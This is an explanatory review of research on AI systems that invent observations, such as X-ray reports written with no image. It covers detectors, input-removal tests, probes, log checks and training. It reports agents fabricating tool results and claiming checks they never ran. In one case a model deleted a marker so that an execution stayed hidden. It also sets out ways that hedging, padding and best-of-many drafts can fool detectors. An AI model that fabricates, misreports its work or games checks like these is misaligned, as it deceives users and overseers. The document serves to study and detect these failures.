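Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much an error's consistency affects its detection. They asked four small open models questions from two trivia and science sets, and sampled 15 more answers whenever a model was wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original error. They then tested how well several methods distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUCs across models and question sets.

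| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance is partly a result of how the test was designed. Tan and colleagues chose the repeated errors for agreement across samples, so those errors should have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary. The drops in performance for token probability and P(True) are more informative, because neither measure was used to select the errors.

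The number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly as models grew, while the number of varying errors fell sharply. If that trend continues, checking whether a model's answers agree will miss a growing share of its errors. A second model can help, since different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently made an error.

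Whether a mirage repeats depends on the question. If the model fills in the kind of image that usually accompanies a question, as Ahmed and colleagues propose, a strong expectation will repeatedly produce the same invention. If a model given no X-ray answers "no pneumothorax" 90% of the time, the chance that ten independent answers all agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the developers set the model to always choose the most probable answer, all ten will agree. A second model with the same expectation would give that answer too.

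Answers to open requests can vary more. Gemini-3-Pro gave a range of diagnoses for each kind of absent image, so semantic entropy might well flag many of those answers. But it might also flag answers based on a real image, such as when the model reads a faint shadow as consolidation in six answers and normal lung in four. Agreement between answers therefore shows how strongly the model's input and training favour one answer, but not how much an image contributed.

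### Detectors that respond to "I don't know"

Wording should be the easiest measure to use, but searching for hedges cannot detect mirages as Asadi and colleagues define them, because these answers contain no hedges.

Kim and colleagues found a related problem in methods that use uncertainty to detect hallucinations. They tested seven such detectors on two small open models' answers to factual questions, and sorted the wrong answers into three groups. In the first, the model expressed uncertainty. In the second, at least one rewording of the question produced the right answer. In the third, which they call confabulations, the model was always wrong and never expressed doubt.

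The detectors gave the openly uncertain answers the highest average hallucination score, 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for errors that rewording could fix. These high scores were the least useful, because a user who reads "I don't know" needs no warning.

The researchers then added an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, and openly uncertain answers rose from 2% to 32%. On average, the detectors missed 50.4% of the remaining confabulations, up from 34.2%, but individual detectors varied widely. A detector tested on a mixture of all three groups can score well by flagging answers that already express doubt.

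Confusing hallucination with expressed uncertainty would be a serious fault in a detector of fabricated observations, because the detector would flag models for admitting that an upload had failed. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that the two should be separated, but only four had done so in their own work.

In their tests, methods that used wording were the worst at detecting confabulations, and methods that used the models' internal states were the best.

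### Certainty with and without the evidence

A more direct approach is to measure how much the evidence changes the model's confidence. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) describes ECLIPSE, a detector that combines this measure with semantic entropy.

ECLIPSE first samples ten answers from the model, given the question and the evidence, and computes their entropy. It then measures the log-probability of the answer under examination twice, once with the evidence in the prompt and once without it:

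lift = ln p(answer | question, evidence) − ln p(answer | question)

Suppose a company filing lists revenue of $81.8 billion. If the model assigns that answer a probability of 0.02 without the filing and 0.80 with it, the lift is ln 40, or 3.7. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.63, the lift is only 0.05, so the filing made little difference. The program also multiplies the lift by 1 if none of the answer's facts contradict the evidence, 0.5 if some do, and 0 if all do. A logistic regression combines these and other features into a single score.

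Singha built a test from 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with a correct answer and one that he had altered, for example by changing $81.8 billion to $94.2 billion. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ECLIPSE had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for entropy alone. It flagged 93% of the altered answers with a precision of 81%, which implies that it also flagged about 22% of the correct ones.

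Entropy, as Singha defines it, depends only on the question and the evidence, which are the same for the correct and altered answers in each pair. Both answers should therefore have about the same entropy, so an AUC near 0.50 follows from the design of the comparison and does not show that semantic entropy fails on real errors.

About 85% of the altered answers contained a wrong number, a swapped name or a reversed claim, and only 15% added something absent from the evidence. The test therefore mostly covers contradictions, which one of ECLIPSE's features checks for directly. Singha acknowledges that this may inflate the result and that the study contains few errors a model made on its own.

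The 92% cut in the hallucination rate reported in the title applies when the system keeps only the 30% of answers that it scores as safest. Of the 60 answers kept, two were false with ECLIPSE and 26 with entropy alone. When the system kept 90% of the answers, the hallucination rates were 44% with ECLIPSE and 51% with entropy alone.

Singha made the usual assumption that a high maximum token probability would lower the estimated risk of hallucination, but in the fitted model it raised the estimate. The features overlap heavily, so the direction of any one feature's effect is hard to interpret. The result is therefore only a hint that high token confidence can be a warning sign.

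ECLIPSE also needs real token probabilities, which some providers do not offer. When Singha used rough estimates of them for Claude 3 Haiku, the AUC fell to 0.59, although the change of model may account for some of the drop.

Researchers have applied the same idea to images. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) compares the likelihood of a claim given the real image with its likelihood given a version without the relevant visual information. If the claim is equally likely in both cases, the image has not contributed to it, though the claim may still be plausible. *HEDGE* (2025) describes VASE, a method that compares semantic entropy for the original image and for altered copies.

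If no X-ray reached the model, the prompts with and without the X-ray are identical and the lift is zero. That would reveal the invented report, provided that the program has a record of which evidence should have been there. It would not catch the misrouted scan, because another patient's X-ray raises the probability of that patient's findings. Singha gives a similar warning about evidence that is coherent but false.

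### Asking models to audit themselves

Developers could also ask a model which of its claims lack evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested this with invented details about users rather than images. Its benchmark, MirageBench, gives a model three facts about a person, such as their job and a hobby, and one of six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. The model then sorts its own claims by how well the facts support them.

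A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the same answers by the evidence standard rather than the accuracy standard. It counted a claim as over-inference if the claim relied on a stereotype or had no basis in the three facts, even if a hidden profile showed that the claim was true. On a sample of 400 claims, the model's decisions about over-inference matched a human annotator's 95% of the time.

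All 12 models over-inferred, at rates of 35% to 49%. The tasks encouraged some of this. One task was to describe a stranger's home from three facts about their work and hobbies, which nobody can do without guessing. The rate was 58% for that task and 27% for choosing a gift.

Models that reported less over-inference tended to receive worse scores from the judge. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge put the figure at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 reported the highest share, 58.2%, but the judge put the figure at 43.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models apply a stricter standard to their own claims.

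The rank correlation across models was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no real relationship. Leaving out the two models that reported the least, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, weakens the correlation to −0.33. The safer conclusion is that a low self-reported rate is not evidence that a model invents less.

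Self-audits were more useful within a single model, where they helped identify which responses contained more over-inference than that model's median response, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.83. A developer could therefore set a threshold for one model but should not apply it to another. The models also did much better when asked directly to list what they could infer and cite the supporting facts, with the judge finding errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences.

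### How people read an AI system's confidence

People may attribute confidence to an AI system even when it expresses none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 people watched another person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated how confident each choice seemed from 0 to 100. The same rules generated the person's and the robot's choices and response times, but the average rating was 54.2 for the robot and 45.7 for the person.

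The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (56.8 against 48.0). It was smaller in a quiz about the populations of countries (63.2 against 59.1), and there was no overall gap when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, participants were more likely to change their answer after advice from an algorithm than after equally good advice from a person.

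Prior beliefs about ability seem to cause at least part of the effect. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two algorithms perform equally well, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (58.9 versus 55.1).

These agents made choices without writing any text, so the experiments do not show how people weigh hedges in a chatbot's reply. But they suggest that removing confident words might not be enough to make readers cautious. Participants also read faster choices as more confident, and a chatbot can return an invented X-ray report within seconds.

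### Hedging without looking

A model can pass a confidence check by hedging everything. If every finding "may" be present, no claim is much more confident than its evidence warrants, and the detector has nothing to flag. But the user loses information, because a clear finding on a real film reads the same as a guess.

Hedging can also lower a measured mirage rate without reducing fabrication, because Asadi and colleagues' automated judge did not count an answer as a mirage if it showed uncertainty. Suppose a model receives 100 questions without images, says the image is missing in 40 answers and invents an image in the other 60. Its mirage rate is 60%. If developers train it to write "there appears to be consolidation" instead of "there is consolidation" in 45 of the invented reports, and the judge treats this as uncertainty, the rate falls to 15% even though the model still invents 60 images.

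Whether a particular phrase counts as a hedge depends on the judge. In one example of a mirage from Asadi and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro uses the words "appears to be" when describing a nonexistent brain scan. The phrase is common in medical reports, so a judge may reasonably treat it as professional style rather than an expression of doubt. This makes the measured mirage rate sensitive to small differences in wording that are unrelated to whether the model received an image.

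Fixed word lists have a similar weakness. According to Ahmed and colleagues, *Mirage Probes* detects uncertainty with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. A pattern that looks for "may" would match "pneumonia may require antibiotics", which expresses no doubt about the film, but miss "I would lean towards pneumonia", which is a hedged diagnosis. A better rule would score separately whether the answer describes an image and whether it admits that the image is missing, so that hedging could not offset the penalty for an invented description.

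A developer can also manipulate the other measures without giving the model any more evidence. Training the model to state its average accuracy as its confidence every time gives it a low calibration error. Reducing the randomness in its answers increases agreement and would also improve the consistency term in Provenance Density.

### Sound answers that look overconfident

A detector that compares wording with visible evidence will flag correct answers to the most ordinary questions. The one-word answer "Canberra" has no hedge or source, and neither does a genuine X-ray report that states "the heart is of normal size". Adding "probably" would stop the detector from flagging them but make both worse.

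Easy questions also cause trouble for methods that compare confidence with and without the evidence. If a model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99, an encyclopedia article can hardly raise it, so the lift is close to zero even if the model read the article carefully.

Normal medical findings have the same disadvantage. Suppose a model gives "no pneumothorax" a probability of 0.90 before it sees a film and 0.99 after it examines a healthy one. The lift is ln(0.99/0.90), or 0.10. If the film instead shows a collapsed lung and the probability of "pneumothorax" rises from 0.10 to 0.99, the lift is 2.29. A threshold of 1 would flag the routine finding and pass the unusual one, although the model read both films correctly.

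Semantic entropy wrongly flags answers that differ only in detail. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the program put them in separate groups and classified the answer as a confabulation. Questions with several right answers are harder still. If a user asks for one cause of pneumonia, a model could correctly name a different bacterium or virus in each of ten replies and still receive the highest possible entropy.

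## Checks that go beyond the text

All three heuristics use only the finished answer, so they give the same score to a genuine X-ray report and an invented one with the same wording. A checker needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a second run of the model, its internal activations or a record of what the software did.

### Removing the input

Asadi and colleagues want evaluations of image models to routinely include input-removal tests, which compare a model's answers with and without its input. They suggest treating a close match between the two sets of answers as a warning sign.

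A changed answer is evidence of reliance only if answers change more often than they would by chance. Suppose a model ignores X-rays and reports consolidation 70% of the time and clear lungs 30%. Two of its answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether or not it has the X-ray. The program therefore has to sample several answers under each condition. If the model reports consolidation in 19 of 20 answers with the X-ray and in 6 of 20 without it, the X-ray almost certainly made a difference.

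Even if the answer changes when the image is removed, the model may be responding only to whether an image is present. A model that writes "no image attached" when there is no film and "normal" for every film it receives would show this change without reading any film. Swapping in another patient's film would reveal the problem.

*ECG Mirage* (2026) made this comparison with electrocardiograms (ECGs). A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, predicted whether patients would need intensive care and whether their condition would deteriorate. The table gives its balanced accuracy after training with the paper's method. Guessing scores 50%.

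| Prediction | Patient's own ECG | Another patient's ECG | No ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 70.6% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Deterioration | 67.5% | 62.0% | 55.6% |

When predicting deterioration, the model scored about 12 points lower without the ECG. More than half of that difference came from having any ECG at all, and only 5.5 points depended on having the right patient's ECG. A version trained with LoRA, a common method that needs little compute, predicted better overall but scored about the same with the right patient's ECG, another patient's ECG or no ECG, so little of its higher accuracy came from the ECG.

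### When the answer stays the same

Getting the same answer with and without the image is weak evidence of a mirage if the question alone makes that answer likely. In the earlier pneumothorax example, a model that reads every film correctly but answers "no" when given no film will give matching answers for all 90 healthy patients. A program that treated every match as a mirage would flag those 90 correct readings.

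Across all 100 patients, however, the test is informative, because this model's answer changes for the ten with a collapsed lung, while the answer of a model that ignores the films never changes. Input removal is therefore better for auditing a model than for checking one report. Like ECLIPSE, it does not flag the misrouted scan.

The test is most useful when the question's wording contains few clues to the answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a photograph contains a particular object. Without the photograph, accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%, close to chance. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy without images, but on benchmarks whose questions contain more clues.

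By this measure, the POPE models do use their images. Lan and colleagues then made smaller changes, using only photographs that contained the object. When they blacked out the object itself, the models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time. Some of those answers are reasonable guesses, since a black shape on a baseball player's hand is probably a glove. When they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, which hid its outline, the range fell to between 44% and 84%.

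In a harder test, Lan and colleagues replaced the object with an unrelated one. The six models they report on still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time, even though the right answer was "no" (assuming the edit left no other object of that kind in the picture). Removing a whole image can therefore show that a model uses images without showing that it checks the part the question is about.

Comparing probabilities can reveal an influence that comparing answers misses. Lan and colleagues measured the margin between the two answers:

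margin = ln p(yes) − ln p(no)

If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 60% when the object disappears, the answer stays the same but the margin drops from 2.94 to 0.41. In the study, the margins shrank after each kind of edit but usually stayed well above the level without an image. This version of the test requires the model's output probabilities.

Lan and colleagues also gave the models a third option, "unknown". With no image, six of the seven models never chose it and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. But when heavy noise covered the photograph, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%.

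### Input removal in a working system

*MARCUS* (O'Sullivan, Asadi and colleagues, 2026), the companion study that Asadi and colleagues cite, describes a system that runs the comparison before the user sees an answer. The system interprets ECGs, heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI. It has one specialised model for each kind of test and an orchestrator that sends the models questions and combines their answers.

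AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the guide to the system's code, describes the procedure in three steps. The orchestrator rewords each question three times and compares the specialised model's answers. It then sends the question without the image and flags the response if the model answers with similar confidence. Finally, it computes a score from how well the answers to the rewordings agree and how much difference the image made. A low score triggers a refusal or a warning. The procedure takes at least four model runs per question instead of one.

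Asadi and colleagues report that the protocol cut the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing its diagnostic accuracy, although each specialised model still produces mirages on its own. AshleyLab reports a rate of about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think.

The zero is less impressive than it looks because of how the project counts mirages. *MARCUS Evaluation Framework* defines a mirage as a response in which the model reports a finding both with and without the image, and the patient does not have it. The orchestrator suppresses answers that are similar with and without the image, so it removes these cases almost by definition, and the document attributes the zero to this design. The rules also exclude invented findings that happen to be true and invented normal reports, such as GPT-5's description of clear lungs. A stricter evaluation would also count the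 correct readings that the orchestrator suppresses because they could be predicted from the question alone.

### Signals inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, may differ between a mirage and a real description even if the wording is the same. *Mirage Probes* trained small classifiers, called probes, to find such differences in responses that models wrote with the image present.

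The study drew its labels from an input-removal test, which ran each question with and without the image. It labelled the with-image response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer and the word similarity between the two responses exceeded 0.7. This similarity compares word counts and ignores order. "There is a small right effusion" and "There is a small left effusion" share five of their six words and score 0.83, which shows why the rule also requires the same answer.

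A response counted as non-mirage-like if the model, run without the image, expressed uncertainty or wrote that it could not answer. The study set aside cases where the model answered confidently both with and without the image but gave different responses. The difference could mean that the model used the image or that it produced another mirage.

These labels have the same main weakness as input removal. A model that examines a healthy film and writes "no pneumothorax" will still get a mirage-like label if it would have written the same thing without the film.

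To stop the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, the study reworded each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy after training on these pairs, with three benchmarks combined, where guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | What it needs | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
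| Word-based | The response | 65% | 52% |
| Single-response probe | Activations from the run with the image | 72% | 61% |
| Difference probe | Activations from both runs | 92% | 77% |

The difference probe subtracts a model's activations without the image from its activations with the image. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, it reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. But anyone who can run the model both with and without the image can also compare the two answers directly. The study produced its labels by making that comparison, so some of the probe's accuracy probably comes from this overlap.

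A single-response probe would be more convenient because it could check each answer without a second run, but its results are modest. On a larger set without matched pairs, the word-based classifier scored higher than the linear single-response probe, with 76% against 71% for Ovis and 73% against 59% for Qwen. When Ahmed and colleagues used the released probe code as a detector, 13.1% of responses to unusable images were still mirages, compared with 6.4% for a model they had trained to decline.

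*Mirage Probes* also separates mirages that follow the question's wording from those in which the model forms a false image internally. Removing textual clues from the training data could reduce the first kind but probably not the second.

The evidence for this split is indirect. The study measured how much the question's text helps a model find the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?":

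index = ln p(correct answer | question) − ln p(correct answer | bare prompt)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less likely, yet the model still produced mirages. An automated annotator judged that 98% of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD involved questions a person could not answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. The paper infers that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from false images, and suggests that this is why probes recognise them more easily.

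However, benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as question format and length, and any of these could affect the probes. Separating the questions by whether a person would need the image did not make the probes more accurate. The study also detected no signal in the parts of the model that first process the image, so a false image, if there is one, would have to form later, in the language model. The paper presents the split as a hypothesis and leaves a causal test to future work. Such a test would alter the suspected activations to check whether one kind of mirage disappears.

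### Comparing claims with the log

Claims about actions are easier to check because the software that carries out an action can record it. The table shows what a log can establish for three common claims.

| Claim | What the log can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened the page" | The software fetched this address and returned this text | Whether the summary matches the text |
| "I ran the tests" | This command ran and ended without an error | Whether the tests cover the change |
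| "The account balance is $310" | The database returned 310 for this account number | Whether it was the right account |

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used logs to measure how often agents report results from tools that never ran. The study gave 13 agents tasks with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs ended in a fabricated result. These are lower bounds, because the rule for spotting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

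In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model received no tool result, the model's output contained both a tool request and a final answer. The surrounding software accepted the answer and stopped without running the tool. Someone reading such an output would see, for example, a properly written request for the weather in Mumbai, followed by a temperature. The log therefore has to come from the program that runs the tool, not from the model's text.

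The result also depends on the software around the model. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs in Gurram's setup, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

Three annotators judged 100 agent runs from only the answer and a description of the task, and they missed many invented results. Gurram's log-based rules could score 85 of the runs, and the resulting scores differed from the annotators' majority judgment on 18. In eight of those 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool, and the annotators had accepted it.

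A recorded call does not make the answer right, though. In another experiment, Gurram intercepted each agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. When the altered call ran without errors, 71% of final answers were wrong, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the change. A check that only looked for a weather call would have passed these runs. A better check would also compare the city in the call with the city in the question. Because Gurram inserted the errors, the experiment does not show how often agents choose wrong arguments on their own.

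Checking an answer's figures against the log is also error-prone. Gurram tested a rule that withheld any answer containing a number absent from every tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule withheld 62 answers, but only 24% of them would have been wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. This was partly because the rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. These percentages are rough because the method for deciding which answers were wrong was crude.

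A log may also show that the model did not have enough information for its claim. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) built small tables with one missing value that the model could look up with a single call. A program tried every permitted value in the gap to see whether the correct answer changed. If it did, any definite answer given without the lookup was unsupported, even if it was right.

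Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses, although the instructions told it not to assume anything. Gemma 4 always made the call and gave no unsupported answers. In a separate experiment with Qwen, the program found 21 unsupported answers, of which ten were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After the program requested the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the other 11. The method works because the program can list every possible value of one field in a table, which it could not do for an X-ray.

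A missing log entry can also mislead. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that Claude Code, a coding agent, made an explicit call to open a file of project rules in 23 of 60 steps under one condition and 49 of 60 under another. But the software adds the file to the model's input automatically, so the model had received the rules even when it made no call. A detector that treated "no call" as "not read" would have flagged true statements about the file.

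Logs are most reliable when the agent cannot change them. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a file could run in place of the software module the agent meant to use. In one trial, GLM-5.3 reported that the file had never run, but independent logs recorded 19 executions. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker the file had left, so an inspection of the final workspace would have missed the execution, but the independent logs had recorded it.

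For a claim such as "the task is complete", developers must also decide what counts as proof. *Soei* (2026) examined 893 episodes in which agents edited code, and classified 27% as ending without any check of the result. An audit of 30 such classifications confirmed 22, so the share would be about 20% if the classifier missed no unchecked episodes. An earlier version of the classifier had put the share at 42%.

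Part of the difficulty is that agents rarely run formal tests, which made up only 4.5% of the checks in *Soei*. More often, they ran the program they had changed. An unchecked edit also counts as a fabricated observation only if the agent claims to have checked it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* used a more direct method, comparing agents' messages with the results of hidden tests, and confirmed 13 of 15 suspected cases of agents claiming too much.

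### Training the model to decline

Developers can also train a model to notice when an input is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues trained image models in two stages with a method called TIDE, which they designed to fill the gap they had identified in standard training.

The first stage adjusts only the part that passes image information to the language model. The program pairs each question with one correct image and four wrong ones, and gives each pair a score s for how well they match. The penalty is

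loss = −ln [ e^(s₀/0.2) ÷ Σ e^(sₖ/0.2) ]

where s₀ is the score of the correct image and the sum covers all five. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, the loss is 0.43. A model that ignores images gives all five the same score and has a loss of ln 5, or 1.61. Training therefore favours telling the images apart.

The second stage presents each of 3,000 questions four times, once with the valid image and once with each of three unusable ones (a blank image, another image of the same kind and an image from another field). It trains the model to answer correctly with the valid image and to write that it cannot answer with any of the others.

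Ahmed and colleagues tested the method in 15 training runs on ten base models. On 1,000 new questions, the original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the unusable images. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%, though the trained models also declined valid images more often. Larger models in one family started with lower rates, but training still reduced them, from 28.1% to 10.1% at 72 billion parameters.

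Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same kind as the correct one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images from another field, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can recognise a blank image without using the question, but to reject another patient's X-ray it must find a mismatch between the X-ray and the question. There may be no mismatch if the question would suit any chest X-ray.

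The researchers then retrained the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the mirage rates on 500 development questions.

| Training examples | All unusable images | Blank | Same kind | Another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
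| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| All four | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |

Training on valid images alone made the problem much worse, because every example rewarded the model for answering. It also raised accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%, so a hospital that adapted a model to its own X-rays in the usual way could raise the mirage rate without noticing.

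The last row tests generic refusal training, in which the model learns to decline questions that can't be answered from a valid image. This left the mirage rate at 77.3%, so it did not teach the model to notice bad images. Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as carefully matched ones, giving a mirage rate of 5.8%.

The first stage seems to contribute less than the second. The results in the table come from the second stage alone, and when Ahmed and colleagues used the first stage alone, mirage rates rose in 14 of the 15 runs. Their mathematical argument for the first stage also concerns a slightly different loss from the one they used. When they trained a model with that loss, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

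The training also reduced mirages on new material. On MMStar, an outside benchmark whose wrong images were constructed differently, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. When the researchers left one of their ten subject areas out of training and tested the model on it, the average rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for a model trained on all ten. Chest X-rays were among the areas where the most mirages remained.

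Training also made the model less sensitive to instructions that demand a direct answer, the kind of prompt with which GPT-5.2 did badly on missing charts. Before training, such an instruction doubled the model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%, but after both stages of training it raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

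## What happens when models are trained on these signals

In most of the tests described so far, researchers applied a detector to models that had not been trained to pass it. But padding, vague claims and hedging can spread when a developer uses the detector's score as a training target or to choose between answers, because these habits improve the score. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

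### Why the signals are cheap to fake

Detail, citations and confident wording are evidence that someone looked only if they are harder to produce without looking. A radiologist who has read an X-ray can easily write down where the shadow is, but one who hasn't must invent a location that a colleague may check against the image. A language model needs about the same computation to write "right lower lobe" whether or not it was given an X-ray.

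Zhang and colleagues base Provenance Density on this idea, which economists and biologists call costly signalling. A signal separates honest reports from fabricated ones if

cost with the observation < benefit of being believed < cost without it

Suppose radiologists gain 5 points from being believed, but an honest one loses 1 point by adding a convincing detail and a bluffer loses 10. Only the honest radiologist will add the detail, which economists call a separating equilibrium. If each loses only 1 point, both will add it and readers will learn nothing from it, which is a pooling equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI has caused this shift from separating to pooling for fluent prose, and the same reasoning applies to the surface signals in an X-ray report.

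They claim that getting a high score again requires effort from the model, because it must carry out laborious verification. In their own program, however, the model writes its answer first and separate software then searches for sources, so the work falls to whoever runs the check. The check took an average of 17 seconds per answer for questions about recent events and 26 seconds for questions about common misconceptions. The difference came from the length of the answers, not from whether they were true.

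The audit gives little sign that fabrication is harder than honesty, which is the condition that matters, since the evidence part of the score did no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues also list ways to inflate the score, such as imitating a trusted web domain or writing pages to rank highly in searches. They leave open whether the delay could act as a signal that is hard to fake or is just an engineering constraint. A record from separate software that the film arrived would come closer to making fabrication harder than honesty, because a model cannot produce one just by writing more text.

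### Training on ratings

Developers often train models on ratings of their answers. When people supply the ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters can't tell whether the model received a film, their ratings can reflect only how its report looks.

The voters in *Search Arena* favoured longer answers and answers with more citations, even counting irrelevant citations. Training on other raters' preferences would push a model in different directions. Skywork-Critic-70B, one of the four models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges, was built specifically to rate answers. With this judge, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points. Like the other three judges, it favoured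 varied citations. Training on its ratings might therefore produce fewer but more varied citations.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how this kind of training can affect claims about missing information. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In the experiment, an AI shopping assistant had a table of product features, and a customer wanted a particular feature. The table listed that feature as present or absent in the cheapest product, or left the entry out. The next table gives the share of answers in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

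| Entry in the product table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |

In the last row, the model's output includes a feature that its input does not contain, which is close to a fabricated observation. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

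Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the facts. Their Bullshit Index compares p, the probability that the model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question, with y, which is 1 if the model then asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the index is about 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, its claims have no correlation with its probabilities, and the index is 1. A model that denies the statements it rates as likely and asserts the rest also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on those probabilities.

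After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's estimates of the truth had changed less than its tendency to report them. The models were small and are now old, and they were trained on ratings of immediate satisfaction, so the experiment shows what such ratings can do but not how current assistants behave.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

A detector's score can also favour fabrications when no training takes place. Suppose a system writes several drafts and shows the user one that passes the detector. The detector misses 10% of fabrications, the film never arrived, and all eight drafts invent findings. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one draft passes is

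1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, or 57%

If a system writes eight fabricated drafts and shows one that passes the detector, a detector that catches 90% of single fabrications will block all eight only 43% of the time. With 29 drafts, the chance that at least one passes is above 95%. These figures assume that the detector's misses are independent, which they probably aren't, because drafts from one model tend to resemble each other. If the detector always passed or failed all eight together, the chance of showing a fabrication would stay at 10%. The same problem can occur when an agent rewrites its report until a checker accepts it.

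Honest drafts do not necessarily solve the problem, because the detector may rank them below invented ones. The published formula for Provenance Density gives "The film did not arrive" a score of zero because the sentence contains no keyword to match. A system that chose the highest-scoring draft would choose any invented report with a matching source over that sentence.

### Tuning to a published metric

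Developers also compare models on public benchmarks, many of which reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that when a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Giving the model a search tool does not remove the incentive, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

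In the pneumothorax example, 90% of patients have no collapsed lung, so a model that received no film would score 0.9 points on average for answering "no" and none for reporting that the film was missing.

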